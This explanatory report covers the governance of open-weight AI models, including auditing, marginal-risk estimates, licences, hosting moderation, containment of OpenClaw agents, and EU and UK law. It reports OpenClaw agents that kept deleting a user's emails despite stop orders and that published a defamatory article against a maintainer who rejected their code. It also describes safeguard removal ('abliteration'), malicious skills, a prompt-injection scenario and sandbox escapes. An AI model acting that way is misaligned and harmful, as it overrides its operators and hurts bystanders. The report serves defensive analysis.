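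Critics worry that auditors may not be independent, because the developer decides who gets access and can withdraw it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors may seem to risk losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access instead. The developer could then no longer reward friendly auditors with access, but it would still control the machines and could limit what auditors run on them.

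Supervised access can also be unfair. OpenAI had to negotiate at length with each partner, which favours institutions with lawyers and contacts. Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting researchers once for several models, as some genetics databases do.

Researchers also need to repeat each other's work. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that developers regularly retire closed models, after which outside researchers can no longer check earlier results. A developer's safeguards can also hinder research, such as simulations of how people behave online, including how they insult each other. A developer could solve both problems by keeping old versions available and switching off the filters for approved work, but researchers would depend on its willingness to do so.

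### Marginal risk and irreversibility

A developer choosing between these options needs to estimate how much harm publication would add. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for doing this. An analyst first identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then establishes how much of this harm already happens without open models and which defences exist. The remaining steps are to look for evidence that open models make the harm worse, consider how easily people could defend against the increase, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

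Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to two threats. For fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk, because someone with no skill can now use a model that another person has fine-tuned to depict a particular woman. They considered it unrealistic to stop the spread of image models, which run on ordinary laptops and even phones, but they thought that sites could still crack down on the versions made to produce such images.

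In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that open models posed a low marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open one. An analyst repeating the assessment today would have to include GLM-5.3's attacks on Chrome. Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence, so a reader can see which part of the assessment to revise.

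The US government adopted the idea of marginal risk in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time neither justified restricting open weights nor ruled out doing so in the future.

People who favour more caution emphasise that a developer can later publish a safe model it wrongly withheld, but cannot get back the copies of a dangerous one it released. *Guardrails Under Test*, a report on how AI models respond to requests from would-be terrorists, calls open release "potentially catastrophically irreversible", because people can probably remove the safeguards from any open model. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper predicts that the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack will probably involve an open-weight model or a poorly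 safeguarded closed one.

Kapoor and colleagues agree that release is irreversible. They also concede that their test leaves out risks nobody has thought of and does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. But releasing a harmless model is irreversible too, so a developer can't decide which models to withhold from irreversibility alone. It is a reason to examine a model for longer before publishing it, and how much longer depends on what the delay could prevent and what would be lost by waiting.

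### An example with numbers

Suppose that a developer can publish a model now or first give approved researchers supervised access for six months. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has a dangerous ability that earlier tests missed, and that publishing such a model would cause 1,000 units of harm. If the ability exists, the researchers have a 60% chance of finding it, and the developer would then not publish. There is also a 20% chance that someone else will soon publish an equally dangerous model, in which case withholding this one would prevent no harm. Each month of delay loses 2 units of benefit. These figures are illustrative.

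```
harm avoided  = 0.05 × 0.60 × (1 - 0.20) × 1,000 = 24
cost of delay = 6 × 2 = 12
```

The trial is worth its cost. The sum leaves out the benefits lost for good if the trial stops the release, which would happen in only 3% of cases. But the answer changes if other developers are more likely to publish a similar model:

| Chance that someone else publishes an equivalent | Harm avoided | Cost of delay | Better choice |
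|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 | 12 | Trial |
| 60% | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| 80% | 6 | 12 | Immediate release |

The result also depends on the developer's estimate of the danger. If the chance of a missed ability were 2.5% instead of 5%, the trial would only break even in the first row. However, developers can at least test for dangerous abilities, whereas they have little control over their competitors.

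Recent history suggests that the chance of an equivalent release is often high. Steven Adler, who used to lead tests of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, notes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* that only four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that roughly matched it. Adler argues that society should prepare for dangerous open models, but the same fact weakens the case for any one developer to delay release.

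The example undervalues the trial in one respect, because it leaves out the benefit of delaying a harm that happens anyway. Defenders could use six months to repair their systems. The example may also overvalue the trial, because a small group of approved researchers could easily miss a use that thousands of people would discover. The chance in the first column also depends partly on the developers. If each of them publishes because it expects the others to, that expectation will come true. Solaiman and colleagues recognised this in 2019 and urged AI companies to tell one another more about their plans.

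### Matching access to danger

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose that how open a model is should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model crossed an agreed danger threshold but was valuable for science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. They compare this to UK Biobank, which lets trusted researchers use British health data if they meet its security standards. Others could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, and most of the world would then have no access to them.

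The proposal makes better use of supervised access than an all-or-nothing choice would, but a single leak could defeat its middle tier, as with Meta's release of LLaMA. Verified researchers are probably less likely to leak a model than people who passed a cursory check, because they could lose their careers and institutional affiliations.

Tiered release also depends on agreed thresholds, which do not exist yet. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop them with experts in fields such as biology and chemistry, because formal international standards take too long. As an example of what happens without thresholds, they note that in 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that one company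 can publish a model of a kind that another considers too risky to release. It doesn't show that DeepSeek's model was equally dangerous, because those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons. Developers can also ignore the tiers unless the law makes them mandatory.

### Licences and gated downloads

A developer that publishes its weights can still attach conditions. Meta's rules for Llama forbid harmful and illegal uses, and Hugging Face promotes a family of licences called RAIL that restrict how people may use a model. The developers of BLOOM, a large open language model, chose a RAIL licence, so BLOOM does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

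A licence does not change what the model can do. To enforce it, the developer has to learn of the violation, find out who committed it and bring a case in a court with power over that person. This can work against a company that sells a product under its own name, but is much less likely to work against a foreign army or an anonymous fraudster who runs the model at home. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Llama models had been put to military use in China, although Meta's terms prohibited it. NTIA also notes that such restrictions can be hard to enforce.

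CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* gives an example of how easily people can get around both a licence and trained refusals. The British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism scored models out of 100 on how consistently they refused to help a would-be terrorist. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, but a version with its safeguards removed scored about 3. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists were using the models it tested.

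Licences are still useful for setting out what respectable users may do, and a hosting site can cite a broken condition when it removes a model. But licences deter careful people most, such as the Stanford researchers who held back their model.

In a gated download, users must accept conditions or apply for approval before they receive the files. A gate can give the developer a list of people to warn if a flaw is found later. It can also keep out people who won't identify themselves, unless someone with access passes the files on. Uploaders of altered models use gates too, so a gate doesn't show that a model is safe.

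### What hosts remove and what they leave

After release, hosting sites have more practical control over a model than its developer does. Hugging Face bans content designed to "gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that generates malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. The company can remove a model or close the uploader's account. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) said that the company preferred to help users and uploaders settle conflicts among themselves and would intervene "only when necessary".

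Such rules are harder to apply to models than to pictures or text, because a model may contain illegal material but is also a tool with many uses. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, consider this combination one of the hardest problems online platforms have faced. For example, a model that refuses nothing can help a security tester or a thief, and its file looks the same in both cases.

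*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) shows how unevenly the company applies its policy. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", which means that someone has found and cancelled the pattern inside the model that makes it refuse requests. Here, inspecting models made their safeguards easier to remove, because the technique builds on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused.

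In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. It left up the same uploader's other altered models, including another abliterated GLM-5.3 behind a gate and an "unrestricted" Kimi K3.1. A different user's version of GLM-5.3 also stayed up. It was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

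One possible explanation is that Hugging Face judges a model by its stated purpose, though the last example doesn't fit. If Hugging Face does judge models this way, an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a blander name. When GitHub applies its rules on sexual and extremist material, it can also consider how a project is configured and marketed, according to its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*. That approach is harder to evade but takes more staff time for each model.

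Tech Against Terrorism wants public sites to ban all models with their safeguards removed. In September, using a much broader search than Stokel-Walker's, it counted more than 29,000 Hugging Face repositories that advertised such models. Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite told CBS News that some of the group's recommendations were incompatible with open research, and that "abliterated" does not mean harmful. He cited Hugging Face's own defence against the July attack as an example. That example shows that refusals can block useful work. But the company used the ordinary GLM-5.2, so it does not show that defenders need abliterated models.

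A ban would not stop skilled criminals, who can remove the safeguards themselves with free tools. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that this is still different from offering models without safeguards to everyone. A ban would probably mainly affect people with little skill or patience.

Hosts could do more about models that run on their own servers. Hugging Face's Spaces let people try a model through the site without downloading it, so the company could screen the output, but it has made little use of this control. In June 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics uploaded a computer-generated picture of a woman to nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces and asked for a topless version. Seven produced one, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. AI Forensics found output moderation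 on only 3% of all the Spaces it examined.

Journalists' reports have led to some removals. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* says that reporters found tools for making fake nude images on Hugging Face in 2025, and that the company deleted some of them. But most of the users identified then still seemed to have accounts in June 2026, and many similar tools remained on the site.

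Civitai banned models of real people because of pressure from card payment processors, according to 404 Media. The processors could threaten Civitai's income, but their pressure did not extend to the more than 5,000 copies that users re-uploaded to Hugging Face. Payment processors are also not accountable to the people their decisions affect, and they could press a site to remove lawful models just as easily.

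A host can delete only its own copy of a model. Mirror sites may carry the same files, and people can share them over BitTorrent or keep them on private drives. Removal also has to be fast to make much difference. Tech Against Terrorism found that altered versions of popular open models appear online within three days of the original's release, and in one case within a day.

Hosts have more influence over the largest models. NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests can have more effect. Most people who want to use a model as large as Kimi K3 have to rent machines or use a company that runs it for them. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that specialise in running models know which ones their customers use, so developers could work with them to monitor misuse. General cloud providers, which only rent out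 machines, may not know which models their customers run, and a group with enough chips of its own doesn't need either kind of company.

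## Containing an open AI agent while it runs

Anyone with a copy of a model can run it as an AI agent by joining it to code that lets it use files, accounts and the web. The agent's operator, the person who sets it up and runs it, can limit its actions even when nobody can predict the model's output. In 2023 an anonymous user gave an early agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, but it only searched the web and posted on Twitter. Many people now use agents for useful work, often with access to their mail and passwords.

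The best-known open AI agent is OpenClaw, whose code is public. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger launched it in 2025 as Clawdbot, and it spread rapidly in January 2026. It can use a model hosted by a company or, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, run entirely offline with a model on the owner's computer.

### What an agent's code shows

Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes OpenClaw as a set of written instructions for the model, a connector to services such as email, and a timer that lets the agent start work on its own. Programs like this are built around a short loop:

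```
while not finished:
    action = model(instructions, history)
    result = tools[action.name](action.details)
    history = history + [action, result]
```

The second line gets the next action from the model, and the third line carries it out. The last line adds the outcome to the text that the model receives in the next round. Suppose that `tools` has four entries, for reading mail, deleting mail, opening web pages and sending messages. Anyone who reads the code can be sure that this agent will never delete a photo from its owner's disk. They can't tell whether it will delete mail, because that depends on the model's weights and on everything in `history`, including text that strangers wrote.

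Even the assurance about the photo no longer holds if one of the tools runs any command the model writes. OpenClaw has such a tool, so it can do almost everything the owner could do at the keyboard.

Two people can run identical OpenClaw code and get agents that act quite differently, because an agent's behaviour also depends on files that differ from one owner to the next. One of these, a plain-English file called SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. The standard version includes a line addressed to the agent, "This file is yours to evolve", according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

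### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw's users can add "skills", folders of instructions and scripts, from a public registry called ClawHub. In early 2026 Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi used his OpenClaw agent to help check all 2,857 skills there. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. By 16 February the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones.

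The skills in the main campaign were disguised as tools for tasks like trading cryptocurrency or summarising YouTube videos. Their documentation listed a missing component that the user had to install first. On a Mac, this meant pasting in a Terminal command that downloaded a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

The cause was visible in the skills' public files, although the attackers had encoded part of the command and kept the program that did the stealing on their own server. In two other skills, a single line among hundreds of lines of working code gave the attacker control of the computer. Few users read the files, as with tampered software packages. The Hacker News (2026) traces the problem to ClawHub's policy of letting anyone upload a skill.

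ClawHub then added automatic scanners. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked between February and May. One contained 22 megabytes of padding to evade scanners, many of which skip very large files. Another gave financial advice using a list of products that it fetched from its author's website each time it ran. Links in the list earned the author money. A careful reader of the skill could have seen the instruction to fetch the list, but not what the author would later put on it.

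A sandbox with no saved passwords would have limited what these skills could steal, and a list of permitted network addresses would have blocked connections to the attackers' servers. Neither would have protected a user who pasted the command into their own Terminal, outside the sandbox.

### Installations open to the internet

Owners control OpenClaw through a program that should normally accept connections only from the same computer. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that 21,639 installations were reachable from the public internet on 31 January 2026. Most required a secret token, so a stranger who found an installation could not necessarily use it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard later counted 40,214 exposed installations and judged 63% of the installations it observed to be vulnerable.

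The reports disagree about the cause. Techzine blames a default setting that accepted connections from any network, but Censys and OpenClaw's documentation say the default is local. Anyone can check the default in the public code, but not the settings each owner chose. Techzine also reports that the developers patched the vulnerabilities on 29 January, but most of the installations found were running older versions. Owners could have prevented most of the danger by keeping the default local setting and updating promptly.

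### Agents that acted against people's wishes

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It deleted hundreds, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue, quoted by Willison, said her inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction", in which the program shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit. Her instruction was lost in the process. She asked from her phone what the agent was doing, then told it three times to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer.

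Someone reading the public code could see that OpenClaw shortens long conversations, but not that Yue's instruction would be lost when it did. Read-only access to the mailbox would have saved the emails, as would a rule in the code that blocked every deletion until Yue confirmed it. Alex Polyakov, co-founder of the security company Adversa AI, explains in Help Net Security's *SecureClaw* (2026) that models lose track of instructions from early in a long conversation, and that attackers can tell a model to ignore its security instructions. His company publishes a tool that enforces some rules in code, so he has an interest in the argument, but Yue's experience supports it.

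The same month, another OpenClaw agent harmed someone who had never used it. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting library Matplotlib, rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires that a human understand each change. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes how the agent then published an article attacking his character.

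The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and claimed not to have ordered the article or read it before publication, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Nobody has been able to confirm this claim. The operator left the agent running for another six days.

Shambaugh could not have learned what the agent would do by reading OpenClaw's public code. The operator's version of SOUL.md became public only afterwards. Its instructions, written in ordinary English, were to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", and it contained none of the usual tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

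The operator could have stopped the article by reviewing each post before publication. But when the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me", according to a later post by Shambaugh preserved in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator's one precaution was to run the agent on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh's reputation.

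### Sandboxes, permissions and network lists

A sandbox keeps mistaken or malicious commands from affecting anything outside it. In OpenClaw, the owner has to turn it on. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) describes a home test in which an agent without a sandbox could read, change and delete files outside its assigned folder. The agent refused one request to create a file outside that folder, but refusals are not a reliable safeguard because the model may comply with the next request.

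The drawback of a sandbox is that the agent can't work on anything the owner keeps out of it. Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?* describes sandboxing as a choice about what the owner is willing to let the agent access and is willing to lose.

Sandboxes also have flaws. OpenClaw's developers have fixed several ways to bypass theirs, and a capable model may find new ones, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents by September in which agents escaped their sandboxes. Trail of Bits warns that a virtual machine alone may no longer contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

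Inside the sandbox, the owner can limit the agent's permissions to what the task needs. OpenClaw's security guide recommends starting with the least access that works and adding more later. For example, an owner who wants a summary of their mail each morning can let the agent read messages but not delete or send them, though the owner then has to delete and reply to messages themselves.

Permissions fail when the code that enforces them has mistakes. OpenClaw once had a list of security settings that the agent was not allowed to change. The developers left some new settings off the list, so a manipulated model could have rewritten some of its own limits, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*. The program now lists the few settings the agent may change and blocks changes to the rest, so a setting that the developers forget to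 list stays protected.

Readers can find this kind of flaw in public code. In a post on the OpenClaw site, Steinberger argues that the project became safer quickly because it is open. From January to 30 April 2026, the project received 1,309 security reports, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an audit by Trail of Bits later confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, which the developers fixed. One lesson from the audit was that when an owner withdraws a permission, tasks already running must lose it too.

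This is good evidence that inspection can improve containment, but owners still have to use that containment. In the same post, Steinberger complains that the study *Agents of Chaos* attacked OpenClaw agents with guardrails disabled and no sandbox, then presented the failures as typical. His complaint about the guardrails is fair, but a new installation has no sandbox until its owner turns one on.

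A list of permitted network addresses limits where the agent can send data and what it can download. NemoClaw, a standalone set of controls for OpenClaw, blocks every address not on the list and asks the operator whether to allow it, according to NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026). This is inconvenient when an agent does research on the open web, because the operator must keep approving new sites.

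The list also can't block bad uses of a permitted site while allowing good ones. MJ Rathbun needed GitHub for its coding work, and the article about Shambaugh appeared on a website hosted by GitHub. A list that let the agent do its job would probably have let it publish the article as well.

### Approval, logs and a way to stop

For actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting mail, paying money or publishing a text, the code can require a person's approval. In the loop above, this rule would replace the line that carries out the action:

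```
if action.name == "delete_mail" and not owner_approves(action):
    result = "Refused."
else:
    result = tools[action.name](action.details)
```

The rule would have worked for Yue even after the model lost her instruction, because the check happens outside the model. But by default, OpenClaw runs commands on the owner's computer without asking. The July 2026 version of its guide still describes this default as an intentional choice for owners who trust their set-up.

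Approving an agent's actions takes time and attention. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each takes ten seconds to check, the owner spends about 33 minutes a day on approvals. If only five of those actions are irreversible and the agent asks only about those, the owner spends less than a minute. Asking less often also makes the owner less likely to approve everything out of habit.

A command that looks harmless when the owner approves it can still start something else, because OpenClaw's checks do not cover everything a command may load when it runs, as its guide acknowledges. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) advises owners to treat an action as suspicious if the agent proposes it just after reading a web page or message and the owner did not ask for it.

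Logs help an owner notice a problem and trace its cause, though they don't prevent it. Unit 42 recommends comparing an agent's outgoing connections with the documentation of its skills, which would expose a skill that contacts an undisclosed server. Logs also give attackers something new to steal. OpenClaw stores full transcripts, including any private mail the agent handled, on the owner's disk, where any program with access to the files can read them.

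Someone also has to read the log in time. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to blog about its work, partly so that the operator could follow it without receiving messages. The agent published its attack on Shambaugh on that blog.

Finally, the owner needs a way to stop the agent from outside. Yue's orders to stop went through the same chat as her other instructions, and the program kept running. Auth0, a company that makes login software, recommends a "big red button" that quickly disconnects the agent from other services. Pressing it may leave work half finished, which is usually a minor problem, but it does not restore deleted mail.

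Stopping the conversation may not stop everything the agent has started. OpenClaw can create scheduled jobs that continue after a task ends, and some malicious skills used such jobs to persist after being removed. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, warns that a single planted instruction can turn an agent into a lasting channel for an attacker's commands. After an attack, the owner should therefore also delete unfamiliar scheduled jobs and change the agent's passwords.

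### An agent with mail, web pages and messages

Suppose an agent can read its owner's private mail, open any web page and send messages. The owner asks it to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains hidden text telling AI agents to find the latest password-reset email and forward it to a certain address. The model receives this text together with the owner's request and may follow the hidden instructions. This attack is called prompt injection, and OpenClaw's guide states that nobody has solved it.

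The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of untrusted input, sensitive data and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this attack, but each leaves another problem:

| Ability removed | What this prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private mail | The page can't obtain the password-reset email | The agent could send fraudulent messages in the owner's name |
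| Opening web pages | The hidden text never reaches the model | A stranger could put the same text in an email |
| Sending messages | The agent can't forward the email | The agent could leak the text by including it in a web address that it opens |

Email is especially risky because, as Thoughtworks points out, an inbox combines strangers' text, private information and a way to send messages. An agent with full access to it has all three parts of the trifecta, even without browsing the web.

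The owner could keep sending switched off and close the remaining gap by also restricting the agent to a few trusted sites, but it could then no longer search the whole web for hotels. Alternatively, the owner could use two agents, as OpenClaw's guide suggests. One reads web pages but has no access to mail or other tools, and passes a summary to the agent that does. This makes an attack harder but still possible, since the summary could repeat the hidden instruction. If the owner also has to approve each outgoing message, they could notice that a password-reset email is about to go to a stranger.

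### Operators who do not want limits

All these measures protect an operator who wants them, but one who means harm can leave them off or delete them from the code. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes an operation that scanned the internet for vulnerable systems, stole passwords and other secrets, and used AI to help collect and sort them. Its operator had no reason to add an approval step that would block the theft. A criminal might well use a sandbox, but to protect their own computer rather than their victims' computers.

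If a company hosts an agent's model, it can cut the agent off even when the operator won't contain it. Google banned users for overloading one of its services through OpenClaw, according to TechBullion's *OpenClaw Has 230,000 GitHub Stars and a Security Problem*. But the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between models from several companies so that none could see everything the agent did. Providers could share information about suspicious accounts, but this would mean sharing information about innocent customers too.

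Companies that rent out machines could scan their own networks for exposed OpenClaw installations, block connections to known criminal servers and shut down a machine after a complaint. Censys found at least 30% of the exposed installations on Alibaba Cloud, though it cautions that its view of the internet may have inflated that share. An agent like MJ Rathbun would be harder for cloud companies to detect, because its traffic to GitHub probably looked much like any programmer's. To learn more, they would have to look inside customers' machines, which would expose the data of people who had done nothing wrong.

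An agent that runs on a home computer with an open-weight model involves neither kind of company. Shambaugh pointed out that agents like the one that attacked him can run this way and are very hard to trace, according to Mail.ru's *Искусственный интеллект отомстил айтишнику за отклоненный код*.

According to OpenClaw's guide, small models that fit on a home computer are easier for strangers to manipulate. They are also less useful to a skilled criminal, but they can still do harm. In the October home test, an agent using a model with only about 4 billion weights on a Mac mini could still delete files outside its folder.

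A home agent usually has to use other people's services, such as email or a code-sharing site, to harm anyone else. Those services can limit new accounts, check that a user is human or remove what the agent publishes. Matplotlib's rule that a human must take responsibility for each change kept code from the agent MJ Rathbun out of the library, but the rule did not cover what the agent published elsewhere.

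## What laws on open models require: disclosure, restriction or liability

Someone who deletes every limit from an agent's code can still be taken to court. Laws on open models can require a developer to disclose information or test the model, forbid acts such as distributing a certain tool, or make someone pay for harm. Disclosure and testing duties bind the developer, who has usually lost control of the weights by the time anyone is harmed. A ban or a claim for damages can be enforced against a person who holds a copy, if that person can be found.

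| Measure | Whom it usually binds | Effect on a copy the developer no longer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developer | None directly, though it can warn people who hold a copy |
| Testing before release | Developer | None, but a bad result can prevent the release |
| Ban on an act | Developer, host or user | Applies to anyone the authorities can identify and reach |
| Payment for harm | Whoever a court holds responsible | Applies to anyone the victim can find who is able to pay |

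### The EU's rules for open models

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to developers anywhere in the world who offer a "general-purpose" model in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these rules, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A developer that uploads such a model to a public site for download in the EU has placed it on the market, and the developer, not the site, then has the duties of a "provider". The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act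 imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

A developer that releases a model under an open licence is exempt from three of the duties: writing technical documentation for regulators, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model and, if it is based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. Lawmakers reasoned that publishing the weights, with information about the model's design and use, already makes the model transparent. The developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because open weights don't necessarily reveal much about either.

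Under the Commission's test, a licence is not open if it allows only research or requires special permission above a certain number of users. The test does let a developer forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, if the restriction is proportionate, whereas the Open Source Initiative's definition allows no such exceptions.

The exemption ends when a model presents "systemic risk", meaning that it is among the most advanced models and could do large-scale harm. The act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse a developer from these duties. That is sensible because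 publishing a model's weights, though it can partly replace documentation, is no substitute for testing how much harm the model could do.

A common estimate of the computing used for training is:

```
operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens
```

O'Brien and colleagues studied biology filtering by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Training each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, too few for it to count as general-purpose. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so it would be presumed under the act to pose a systemic risk.

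This threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computing used in training rather than the danger a model poses. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it, although experts and EU governments had urged an update. Article 51 of the act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technological advances make this necessary. A fixed threshold can also miss capable models that took little computing to train. The Commission can add such a model to the list, but that comes too late if the weights are already public.

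Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the new version only if they change it significantly. The Commission's rough test is whether the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant computing threshold. The new provider normally has to document only the changes. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the duties that apply to such models, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how so much retraining would alter the risk.

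Hardly anyone who removes safeguards comes near this limit. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on their own models used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, and would have had to be 600 times longer to reach one-third. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning creates no new provider. This spares the many people who adapt models for harmless purposes, but the amount of computing is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. The one-third rule is only an indication, and the underlying test includes whether the change significantly affects systemic risk. The Commission could therefore try to hold someone responsible for a dangerous modification that used little computing, if it could find out who made it.

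EU law acts on open models mainly before release. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the AI Act. Özcan and colleagues report that the code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor misuse of open models after release. It encourages developers of these models to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the models.

### Bans on tools for making sexual images

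The AI Act also prohibits some AI systems. It exempts openly licensed systems (finished products, as opposed to models) from many of its rules, but Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* points out that the exemption doesn't cover prohibited systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. The first, aimed at "nudification" apps, covers systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

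A provider may not offer a system intended for either purpose. It also may not offer an ordinary image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material "without requiring significant technical modification", unless the system has adequate safeguards. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

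A developer who publishes an open, general image model won't be answerable for what other people's add-on files make it do if regulators consider those files significant modifications. Regulators might not, because add-ons like those Hawkins and colleagues studied are quick and cheap to make. The developer would then need safeguards that survive such add-ons, and nobody has shown how to build reliable ones.

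The regulation's introduction suggests some leniency. When people get around a provider's safeguards, the provider need only take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the text mentions open-source releases as an example. The possible safeguards it lists include cleaning the training data, which the developer of an open model can do before release, and detecting abuse, which the developer can do only on machines it controls.

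It is also unclear whether the ban covers weights published without a finished app. The Swedish writer Alexandersson (2026) argues in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that a person who modifies a model and offers a complete system for making the forbidden images may fall under the ban, but that this is less clear for someone who distributes only the weights. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

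The regulation applies the ban on using such systems to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes such images at home is therefore more likely to face a national criminal charge. Alexandersson, however, believes that the ban extends to private individuals.

National law can also make the tool itself illegal. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed or altered to produce child sexual abuse images. The maximum penalty was five years in prison. The definition included information in electronic form, so it should cover an add-on file as well as a complete program. Because possession is enough, police who seize an offender's computer could bring a charge over the model even if they found no images.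 A copy of Stable Diffusion that nobody had adapted for this purpose would remain legal.

An offence like this can apply to private copies, which the developer's duties cannot, but the police have to find the copies first. The EU has started with easier targets. On the first day of its ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading. That may make finished apps harder to find, but it won't affect the add-on files on sites such as Hugging Face.

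### American laws and proposals

In July 2024, NTIA recommended that the US government monitor open-weight models and prepare to act, but not restrict them yet. The government would first collect evidence by supporting research and, if appropriate, requiring audits. NTIA also wanted it to track how long open models take to match closed ones. The government would then compare the evidence with agreed danger thresholds, and could respond by restricting access to particular models. NTIA wrote the report under an executive order from President Biden that President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

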